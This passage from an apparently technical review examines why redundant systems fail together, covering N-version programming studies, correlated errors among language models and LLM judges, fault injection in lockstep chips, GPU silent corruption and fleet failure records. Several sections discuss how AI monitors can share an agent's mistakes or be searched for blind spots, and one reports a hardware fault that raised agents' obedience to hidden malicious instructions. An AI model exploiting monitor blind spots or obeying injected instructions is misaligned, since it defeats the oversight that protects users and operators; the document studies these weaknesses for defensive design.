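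Their most convincing answer on the 82 faults was that UCLA had counted identical mistakes in the code, but safety depends on whether two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs often failed together because of mistakes that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), which they wrote with a colleague, examines these mistakes in detail. UCLA hadn't published the data needed to test whether its programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran this test on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

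These university experiments couldn't show whether professionals would do better, because all the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson suggested that students' errors might be more random than professionals', in which case professionals would share more failures. There is little evidence for this, although their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, produced several faults that other programs shared. The programs were also only a few hundred lines long, so this experiment couldn't show whether separate teams share faults in the connections between parts, which are common in large systems.

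In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three versions failed, on average, nearly 20 times less often than a single version. If versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 650 times less often.

### Thousands of contest programs

Twenty-seven programs are too few to show reliably how the benefit of a second version changes as programs improve. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used a much larger sample from the Online Judge, a website that sets programming puzzles and automatically checks the answers. It analyzed 36,123 programs for one puzzle and then 89,402 programs for 60 puzzles.

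In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, van der Meulen used only each person's first attempt at a puzzle and typically ran it on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. He then calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail on the same input. To simulate better programmers, he removed the least reliable programs from the pool and repeated the calculation.

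For reliable programs, both members of a pair failed together about 100 times less often than a single program failed, on average. Unreliable programs were close to independent. If each program fails on one input in ten, an independent pair would fail together ten times less often than a single program, and pairs of poor programs nearly achieve this. If each program fails on one input in 100,000, an independent pair would fail together 100,000 times less often, and the typical improvement of 100 times is only a thousandth of that. Better programs fall further short of independence, probably because careful programmers eliminate the easy mistakes and are left with the ones that many people make.

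The variety of mistakes was small compared with the number of people making them. About 13,600 people attempted one of the puzzles, and around 8,000 got it wrong the first time, but the first attempts produced only 258 different patterns of success and failure across the test inputs. Pairing programs in different languages reduced shared failures a little further, but van der Meulen and Revilla judged the benefit low.

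Van der Meulen also tested something closer to a safety processor, a short check of whether a program's answer is plausible. These checks helped much less than a second full program, and much less consistently, because whether a check matched the mistakes people made was largely luck. For many puzzles he couldn't devise a useful check. If the answer is just yes or no, for example, a check may only be able to confirm that the program gave one of the two.

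A safety island is far too slow to run a second version of a neural network, so its benefit may be closer to that of the plausibility checks than to the hundredfold improvement. But the checks helped reliable programs as much as unreliable ones. These results come from short puzzles, and most of the programmers were probably university students, so the hundredfold figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for industrial software.

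### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Developers could instead spend the money for extra versions on improving a single version. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that extra versions are the better investment, and *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his reasoning. Hatton accepted that versions share failures, but thought that three programs of ordinary quality with a majority vote could still be more reliable than one program that took the same total effort. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting made failures 19 times rarer, so a developer who spent three times as much on one version would have to make it 19 times more reliable to match that.

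Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the versions improved, but Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. They removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time and recalculated the improvement from voting. It fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92, although by then very few failures were left to count.

NASA's data mostly showed the opposite trend. NASA had tested its 20 programs under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. In conditions where single versions failed about six times in 1,000, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 64. In conditions where they failed about four times in 100,000, voting only halved it. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume the advantage measured on mediocre programs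 will hold for good ones.

The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) presents the case for a single version. It cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who concluded that a developer with limited time and money should almost always build one reliable program rather than three that vote. However, extra testing may not remove the faults that matter most here, which are those that make several programs fail together. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a study of eight programs found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch them. Testers may well overlook the same special cases as programmers.

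A simple safety processor changes this calculation because it may cost far less than a second full version. But for the most demanding uses, no practical experiment could show that its failures are independent of the main system's. US aviation regulators expect critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and 1,000 machines running continuously would take 114 years to accumulate that many hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

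### Programs written by AI agents

AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with them again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the missile program, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Over a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

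Writing programs in different languages didn't prevent them from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs in different languages where each program had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. When checking whether these points fit inside a circle of radius 6, the programs would incorrectly output "no".

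A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a developer who used any one of them would have done at least as well as with any vote, but the developer would have had to know beforehand which source to trust. The task is also an unusual test of AI because its specification has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

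*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader range of tasks, testing 12 models on 224 contest problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, this fell to 27%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

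Even so, groups of programs from one model were slightly more reliable overall. With five programs voting, such groups passed every test 94% of the time, compared with 91% for groups from different models. Strong models produced more of the programs that passed the initial screening, so their programs probably made up more of the single-model groups. This suggests that a few good programs with similar weaknesses can be more reliable than a more varied group of worse ones. Shared failures were more common on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows, which is worrying for safety processors because they matter most in unusual conditions.

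### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

An AI monitor, such as one of Sentry's classifiers, mostly reads and judges text instead of writing programs, so experiments on how models answer questions are more relevant to it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

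Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often than models from different developers. After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, the difference was about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. In a third test, where 20 models rated job applicants' résumés, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy had a larger effect. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Buying a monitor from another company may therefore reduce the overlap in errors only a little, and the overlap could grow as models improve.

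Random guessing is a weak baseline for these figures, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated people would often choose the same ones. In addition, some answers counted as wrong are actually correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. For six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, although most questions in the test didn't have this problem.

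The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It leaves out those where one model was wrong and the other could have raised an alarm, so it does not measure the chance that a monitor will miss another model's mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can fail when models share the same mistakes. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so correct models were often outvoted, which can't happen to a monitor that can stop an action by itself.

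### Models that judge other models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They also gave the models a multiple-choice version of the questions and used it to measure how similar each judge was to each model it graded:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).*

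Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of zero means the two models agree no more often than that.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. In the multiple-choice test, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

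A judge without an answer key must rely on its own knowledge, so if it shares a model's mistake, it is likely to mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This method inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, but in the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The results may differ because the tasks did, or because one group measured agreement between answers and the other measured failures on the same tests. Both groups used models that are well behind today's best, so it isn't clear which pattern would hold for a current AI system and its monitor.

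A designer choosing a monitor needs to know how often both models will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this as

*P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the fractions of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. As in the formula for deliberately different programs, the first term is the prediction under independence and the second is the covariance.

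Researchers tested 15 models on true and false claims, partly with probes. These are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

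An example shows why lower correlation may help so little. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and with a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%. A designer might therefore gain more from a more accurate monitor than from one made by a different company. Testing the particular pair would be better still, because the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

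Adding more monitors also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

### From test questions to live monitoring

In most of these experiments on language models, each model answers fixed questions separately. A monitor in a data centre instead reads what an agent has written or done, perhaps over thousands of steps, and decides whether to intervene. The monitor might share fewer failures with the agent than these experiments suggest, because recognising a dangerous command can be easier than avoiding one while solving a hard problem. But Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work, since the agent's reasoning could lead the monitor to the same wrong conclusion.

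Fixed questions also can't show what happens when an agent searches for its monitor's mistakes. A model's knowledge of Colombian law is weak evidence of whether it would notice sabotage in a long piece of code.

Operators can measure some shared errors on live data without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving two models a pair of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. For example, an operator could ask two monitors separately whether a command deletes a backup and whether it leaves the backup intact. If both monitors say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. But if both wrongly say that the command leaves the backup intact and doesn't delete it, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The method exposed between 5% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the models and how the researchers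 read their answers.

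## Laboratory tests of faults that cross the boundary between processors

Two processors can fail together even if their programs share no mistakes, because a disturbance in a common power supply or clock can reach both. This could take years to happen by chance, so engineers cause faults on purpose, in a real chip or a simulation, and count how many the checks catch.

### Injecting faults and counting the results

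Fault injection means introducing a chosen fault at a chosen place. An engineer might force one wire in a simulated circuit to stay at 0 or 1 (a stuck-at fault), or use software to flip a bit in a real chip while a program runs. The engineer then compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. The fault may have had no effect, the system may have detected it or crashed, or the system may have produced a wrong output without raising an alarm (silent data corruption).

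Coverage is the share of faults that the checks detect, but people differ on which faults to include in the total. Suppose an engineer injects 1,000 faults, of which 700 have no effect, 270 are caught by the checks and 30 cause silent corruption. The checks caught 90% of the faults that mattered, but a manufacturer could also truthfully say that 97% of all injected faults were either harmless or caught.

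Beam tests are less precise but more realistic. Experimenters put a working chip in a beam of protons or neutrons, which can strike any part of it, including parts that a simulation leaves out. They count the errors and divide by the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre. The result, called the cross-section, is the effective area of the chip's weak spots.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton-beam test of a TPU, Google's own AI accelerator. Silent corruption occurred once per 14.4 to 20 rad, a unit of radiation dose. One rad was about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so at 20 rad per error the cross-section was

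*1 ÷ (20 × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹ cm².*

Uncorrectable memory errors, which the chip reports, occurred once per 44 rad, and crashes occurred once per 5,000 rad. Silent corruption was at least twice as common as reported memory errors and at least 250 times as common as crashes.

### How much lockstep detects

In *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment*, Kottke and Steininger (2004) tested a simulated pair of cores in which the second ran 1.5 clock cycles behind the first. They injected a stuck-at-0 and a stuck-at-1 fault at every gate input, 114,662 faults in all. Of these, 8,263 had no visible effect on the test program. The checks caught the other 106,399 within 1.5 cycles.

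However, in 15,619 cases the faulty core had already written something wrong to memory or another device. Kottke and Steininger then added a circuit that holds back each write until the comparison finishes. In a second round of tests, no faulty write got through undetected, but every write took two cycles longer.

The 100% coverage is less impressive because each fault struck only one place. If a wire is stuck in one core, the other core still calculates the right answer, and the comparison easily detects the mismatch. The experiment did not include disturbances of the clock or power supply, which Kottke and Steininger addressed by reasoning.

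One of those arguments concerns the clock wiring. If the clock signal fails on the branch that feeds the second core and the circuits that delay the first core's output for comparison, both the second core and the delayed output freeze. The two frozen values probably match, so the comparator raises no alarm. Meanwhile the first core keeps running and resetting the watchdog, with nothing checking its work. Routing the clock past the second core before it reaches the first fixes this. A single break then either stops the first core, which the watchdog detects, or freezes only one side of the comparison.

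*Trikarenos* (2024) describes a chip with three cores in lockstep. In simulated fault injections across the whole chip, 99.10% of faults still led to correct results. The figure was 100% within the three cores, so all the faults that prevented correct results were in the rest of the chip. A vendor that quotes only the coverage of its lockstep cores is therefore describing only the best-protected part of the chip. Beam tests of the manufactured chip also produced some errors that lockstep couldn't correct. These had a cross-section below 5.36 × 10⁻¹² cm², about a sixth of the figure for correctable errors, which was up to 3.23 × 10⁻¹¹ cm².

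A fault in the comparator's alarm could also hide a mismatch between the cores. *SYNFI* (2022), an analysis of a security chip called OpenTitan, identifies the shared error signal as a point where a single fault could do this. Kottke and Steininger send their error signal over two wires that must carry opposite values and swap them at every check, which makes a stuck wire detectable.

### Disturbances that reach both cores

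Signals have to pass through a chain of gates and settle between one clock tick and the next. Lower voltage slows the gates, so during a brief dip the signal on the slowest path may arrive late, and the core stores a wrong value. A clock tick that comes too early has the same effect.

Two identical cores have nearly the same slowest path, and in lockstep without a time offset they use it at the same moment. If a disturbance corrupted one of 1,000 storage cells at random in each core, the two errors would match only about once in 1,000 times. If a voltage dip always corrupts the result from the same slow path, the errors could match nearly every time, and the comparator would receive two equal wrong answers. A bit flip in one core can't cause matching errors because the other core is unaffected.

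Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009), in *Power supply induced common cause faults*, disturbed the power supply of three dual-core designs, two of them commercial chips, to test for faults common to both cores. A pair of cores with no special protection was vulnerable. The most effective countermeasures were a time offset between the cores and voltage monitoring, combined with wider timing margins.

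A time offset should make the two cores' errors differ. Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) go further in *SafeLS* and say that a fault affecting both cores then can't produce identical errors. This seems too strong, because with an offset of two cycles, a voltage dip that lasts ten cycles is still there when the second core reaches the instruction that the first got wrong, and could cause the same error again. Voltage monitoring is a useful complement because it doesn't depend on the two errors being different. The wider timing margins presumably help by keeping the calculations correct until the voltage is low enough to trigger the monitor.

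Separate power rails keep a faulty regulator from affecting both processors, but they help less if the disturbance starts in a supply that feeds both regulators. Tummeltshammer and Steininger wanted to protect systems where a second supply would be too expensive, so their experiments don't show how much separate rails would have helped.

Physical spacing mainly protects against local causes, such as a particle that upsets several neighbouring cells. It does little against a voltage dip, which reaches both cores through the wiring. It gives partial protection against heat, which slows gates down but spreads gradually and unevenly. Steininger and Tummeltshammer (2011), in *Replicated processors on a single die*, found that two cores produce matching errors only if they are disturbed at almost exactly the same place and time, which heat is unlikely to cause. *On the Risk of Fault Coupling over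 the Chip Substrate*, which examines the silicon that the cores share, reached the same conclusion about place and time. Even small asymmetries between the cores greatly reduced the risk.

The industrial standard allows a β of up to 25% for two channels on one chip. In *Analysis of common cause faults in dual core architectures*, Tummeltshammer (2009) asked whether values this high are reasonable for a pair of cores with very fast comparison. The experiments suggest that values this high may be too pessimistic if the cores have an offset and a monitored supply.

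That is reassuring for the lockstep cores inside a safety island, but it applies much less to the island and the accelerator. Only identical errors defeat a lockstep pair, whereas an accelerator and its safety processor can fail in different ways and still cause harm, as in the earlier example of a shared regulator. Small asymmetries do not protect against such failures. An external microcontroller that detects when the island stops signalling is more useful.

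### Measuring and enforcing difference

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has developed several ways to ensure that two cores running the same code are in different states. Its SafeLS design is a conventional lockstep pair with an adjustable offset, typically two or three cycles. Sarraseca and colleagues give the example of brakes that must respond within 200 milliseconds and are controlled by a program that runs every 50 milliseconds. If one run fails, there is time to repeat it, so detecting the error matters more than correcting it immediately.

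Permanent lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one. The centre's alternatives, which Abella and colleagues propose for their safety island, let ordinary cores run redundant copies of a program when needed. SafeDE holds back one core to keep it a minimum distance behind the other, and SafeSoftDR does this in software. SafeDM lets the offset vary and measures whether the cores' states differ, so that the system can react if they become too similar.

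According to *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), SafeDE is unsuitable for programs that run in parallel or need to communicate with outside devices, which would exclude a lot of the software on an AI server. SafeDE and SafeDM also address only common-cause failures, so something else has to compare the results.

The circuits can also differ. A designer could build one adder from a single type of gate and another from a mixture, giving them different slow paths. Alcaide i Portet (2018), in *An approach to quantifying hardware diversity against common cause failures*, proposed measuring this difference by comparing the sequences of gates along the paths through each circuit. Detailed electrical simulations supported the measure for timing faults, the kind that voltage dips cause. A version adapted for manufacturing variations did not correlate strongly with the errors that occurred. Two circuits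 may therefore differ in a way that protects against one cause of faults but not another, so a single "diversity" score could mislead a buyer.

### Silent errors in GPUs running language models

Lockstep takes too much extra hardware to use on a whole GPU, so researchers have measured how faults affect GPUs without it. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100 while it ran six small language models. A single flip disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, mostly by crashing them, and eight flips disturbed 85.6%.

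Silent errors, in which the output changed without an alarm, were much rarer, and their rate depended heavily on which bit flipped. For most of the 32 positions in a register, fewer than about 1% of flips caused a silent error. For bit 30, 23% to 24% did in two of the three model families, GPT2 and Llama 3.2. Flipping this bit can multiply a value by 2¹²⁸ in the number format these calculations use, and in one run it turned roughly 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. A flip at a random position would therefore cause a silent error in roughly 1% to 2% of runs.

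The TPU showed the opposite pattern in the proton beam, with far more silent errors than crashes. The chips and workloads were different, and the A100 test disturbed only registers that instructions were using. Many of those registers hold memory addresses, and a program that uses a wrong address usually crashes. The ratio of silent to detected faults on one accelerator may be a poor guide to the ratio on another.

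Permanent faults, such as those from wear or manufacturing defects, gave yet another ratio. Tung, Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, used over three million simulator hours to inject stuck-at faults into a detailed model of a data-centre GPU (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

About half of the corrupted values were zero, often because a fault in the control circuits had prevented a calculation. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software often checks for to detect errors. Since a silent case contained about 24,000 corrupted values on average, such a check might still catch more than 1% of cases, but relying on it would be unwise. Checking a sum of weights, as in the patent application described earlier, should be better at catching the zeros, because a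 missing product usually changes the total.

A fault can change a model's output without making it worse. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three models on 13 tasks and measured accuracy. The largest average drops were about four percentage points on multiple-choice questions and five on tasks such as writing code. On multiple-choice questions, faults in the calculation of the first word or symbol of the answer did the most damage, and later faults did almost none. Huang and colleagues suggest generating that first word or symbol twice and comparing the copies, a form of lockstep that runs the copies one after the other and adds little computation.

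AI agents add another complication because they act on a faulty output and then see the result. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,814 agent runs, most with two bits flipped in one of the model's weights. Error-correcting memory like Thor's would normally report such a double flip, so the results show what could happen if the error goes unreported or nobody acts on the report.

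Accuracy on a set of smart-home tasks fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. Some agents repeated a single word fragment until they reached their output limit, which a simple counter could detect. Others issued a badly formed command, noticed that it hadn't worked and corrected it. In the most worrying runs, the agent remained fluent and issued a valid command with the wrong number or recipient.

On average, the faults barely changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had made an agent obey such instructions and tested it on the whole set of tasks. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and on tasks involving Slack it rose from 57% to 92%. The agent did its ordinary work as well as before. The fault isn't typical, because they picked it for the harm it had already done, but it is a difficult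 case for a safety processor because the heartbeat signal and most of the agent's output would look normal. Comparing the weights with a stored checksum could reveal the change.

Each experiment starts by causing a fault, so these percentages are not failure rates in service. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes its fault injections as stress tests, at rates above those reported for large training systems.

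### The security record of isolated processors

Attackers also look for shared resources, and vendors' security advisories show that they have found some. In 2017 Intel disclosed flaws in the firmware of its Management Engine, a separate processor built into many computers, that could let an attacker run unauthorised code there. It disclosed in 2018 that a cache shared with ordinary software could expose data from its protected enclaves, and in 2019 that enclaves could also be compromised through the voltage controls they share with the rest of the processor. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the management-controller firmware that AMI supplies to several server makers. The flaw could give an attacker control of the controller.

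The enclave problems came from sharing a processor, so moving the protected software to a separate chip with its own cache and power supply would remove those particular routes of attack. The management controllers were already on separate chips, but their firmware had a weakness that anyone with access to the management network could reach, and many companies' machines used the same firmware. A safety processor that accepts remote commands and updates is exposed in the same way, however far it is from the accelerator.

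### Shared resources that matter, and faults nobody injected

The shared power supply is the coupling factor with the clearest experimental support, because disturbing it made real dual-core chips vulnerable. Tests and analysis also suggest that the comparator's alarm signal and the unprotected circuits around the cores are weak points. Concern about a shared clock is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Shared heat seems less dangerous to a lockstep pair than the closeness of the two cores would suggest.

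These results depend on which faults the experimenters chose to inject. Kottke and Steininger tested faults at every gate input and found none that went undetected, but that doesn't show how their design would handle power dips. Much of the research on AI models still assumes that a fault flips one bit, whereas Tung and colleagues found that single flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions in their simulated GPU. None of these experiments disturbed an AI accelerator and its safety processor at the same time. Testing whether the two fail separately would require briefly lowering the voltage of their shared power supply while a model is running and checking whether the safety processor's alarm still gets out.

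## Failure statistics and accident reports from systems in service

Operators of large fleets record enough faults in service to show which parts fail most. The records are much less useful for studying joint failures, because a fleet may run for years before a processor and its monitor fail together. Accident reports describe joint failures in detail, but investigators write them only after something has gone wrong, so they can't show how often the same safeguards worked.

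### The management processor in NVIDIA's GPUs

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The logs covered Delta's 448 A100 GPUs over 895 days and its 608 newer H100 GPUs over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU hours.

The study also covers the GPU System Processor, which handles each GPU's start-up and management. It is one of the few second processors inside accelerators with a public service record, though it isn't a safety processor. On the A100s, it failed to respond to the driver 3,857 times, about a quarter of all critical errors. Over 99% of these errors either recurred or left the GPU unusable, and all 31 user jobs that encountered one failed. Cui and colleagues call the processor a single point of failure.

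In one case from October 2022, a job had been running for about 85 minutes when the management processor stopped responding. The job failed in the same second. The operators had to let the other work on the server finish before restarting it, and they couldn't use it for new jobs for 23 hours.

The 3,857 errors probably came from a smaller number of separate breakdowns. Cui and colleagues merged identical messages only if they came within five seconds of each other, so a processor that stayed stuck for an hour could add many errors to the count. That would help explain why errors outnumbered failed jobs by more than 100 to one.

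Nearly all these errors occurred with no earlier error on the same GPU, which suggests that they usually began in the management processor or its firmware. Delta's engineers noticed that the errors often coincided with demanding machine-learning benchmarks. A safety processor with the same weakness would be most likely to fail when the accelerator was working hardest. Amazon's cloud division advises customers to turn the management processor off if they care more about stability than speed. Operators might also want to turn off a safety processor that kept stopping their jobs.

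The H100s had three such errors in 2.1 million GPU hours. At the A100s' rate, they would have had about 840. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better drivers and the tighter packaging of Delta's H100s, which share a module with their host processors. An error-prone second processor can therefore become much more reliable within one generation, although the H100 record covers only five months. The H100s did worse on memory, with about three times as many uncorrectable errors per GPU as the A100s over the same length of time.

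The logs also show failures spreading from one part to another. When an A100 lost contact with the unit that manages its power and clock speed, a memory-management error followed 88% of the time and usually ended the job. Of the 1,922 errors on the A100s' NVLink connections, 42% affected two or more GPUs. That share isn't quite a beta factor measured in service, because a link has a GPU at each end, which makes some sharing unavoidable, and because only 43 of the 80 jobs that encountered a link error failed.

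On 36 occasions a server locked up before the driver could record the error. Cui and colleagues reasonably treat these lockups as negligible, since they come to less than 0.5% of the errors on either type of GPU. They would matter much more in a study of safety processors, where the aim would be to find joint failures like these. A fault that disables both a machine and the software that records its faults may leave no entry in the log.

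Hardware can also keep reporting an error without anyone acting on it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of Delta, describes a memory error that persisted for 17 days during the testing period and filled the logs with over a million duplicate entries. The hardware had detected the fault, but no monitor was in place to trigger a reset. One GPU produced 99% of all errors of that type, so the fleet average would have been a poor guide to any other GPU's error rate.

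### Silent corruption in large fleets

Delta's logs contain only errors that the hardware detected. To find silent corruption, an operator has to test machines with calculations whose answers are known, or notice that a result makes no sense. Published rates of silent corruption therefore include only the cases that operators found, and the true rates must be higher.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000, and that a silent corruption event can be expected every one to two weeks in large training runs. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s fits this estimate. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed six of them, or one every nine days, to silent corruption.

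Such errors tend to cluster on particular machines. In a six-month study in 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote roughly 97 petabytes across 3,000 computers and found 500 errors, all on just 100 of the machines. This pattern suggests defective parts more than stray radiation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* likewise describes silent corruption from passing faults as comparatively rare on Earth. The cause matters because repeating a calculation on the same chip will usually expose a passing fault, but a defective circuit may give the same wrong answer twice.

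Meta's latest account, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), covers the first large group of AMD GPUs in a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's. It reports that the rate at which training runs failed on the AMD GPUs more than halved from its peak as engineers resolved new kinds of failure, including silent corruption. The paper gives this only as a relative improvement, so designers can't use it to estimate how many silent errors to expect. It also shows that some types of failure only become apparent when thousands of new chips work together.

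Because Meta buys GPUs from two vendors, it also has an unusual way to check for systematic arithmetic faults. It has trained tens of models on both vendors' GPUs, and the training loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, differed by less than 0.3%. If one vendor's chips had a systematic fault that seriously affected training, the difference should have been larger. The comparison would miss errors too small or too rare to change the average loss, but one such error could be enough to corrupt a single command.

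If one safety processor in 1,000 had a comparable defect, a fleet of 100,000 would include about 100 defective ones, and most would probably respond normally to heartbeat messages. The real number may well be lower, because a safety processor is much smaller than a server's main chips and often runs in lockstep, but no operator seems to have published a count.

### Digital control failures in nuclear plants

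Nuclear plants have used redundant digital controls for decades, so their records come closest to a history of processors guarding dangerous machinery. In 2009 the research institute EPRI sent the US nuclear regulator a review of more than 300 failures and other events involving digital controls. The review's primary finding was that software did not stand out as a source of common-cause failures, according to the covering letter, *Digital Instrumentation & Controls Briefing and Electric Power Research Institute Report* (Larsen, 2009).

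This partly eases the concern about identical code in redundant channels. But even if a plant removed all the shared code, the channels would still share maintenance instructions, settings, replacement parts and the people who install them.

The finding doesn't show that shared software is safe. A protection system spends nearly all its time monitoring a reactor that is running normally, so a bug that appears only during an unusual accident may never show up in the statistics. EPRI's follow-up report still called software common-cause failure "an unsettled technical and regulatory issue".

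The records are another difficulty. For the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026), Idaho National Laboratory searched the event reports that plants filed with the regulator from 2016 to 2023 and an industry database with failures going back to 1997. A companion paper, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), warns that operating experience is limited and that failure modes aren't classified consistently. If one plant records a wrong alarm setting as a software fault and another records it as human error, the count of software failures depends partly on who classified them.

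An older Oak Ridge study, *Investigation of digital instrumentation and control system failure modes*, had the same problem. It searched seven databases, some from outside the nuclear industry, and found the quality of the data too low for its aims.

Even a spotless record proves less than it seems to. The maker of a digital safety platform installed at more than 60 reactors reported billions of component hours without a common-cause failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so after T hours without a failure an engineer can be 95% confident only that

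*λ < 3/T.*

For a billion component hours, the limit is three failures per billion hours. But a common-cause failure strikes a whole group of components at once, so its limit should be calculated from the hours that groups have run. If each plant has 100 components running together, a billion component hours amount to only 10 million plant hours, and the limit rises to one failure per plant in about 380 years. Across 60 plants, that would allow one failure about every six years.

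The calculation also assumes that the next hour will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an agent monitor whose rules keep changing. Countries with nuclear plants have pooled their reports of common-cause failures since the 1990s because each country has so few, and operators of safety processors would probably have to pool theirs too.

### Two guidance computers on Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. It carried two inertial reference systems, computers that use motion sensors to work out a rocket's position and orientation. Their hardware and software were identical. One supplied the flight data while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

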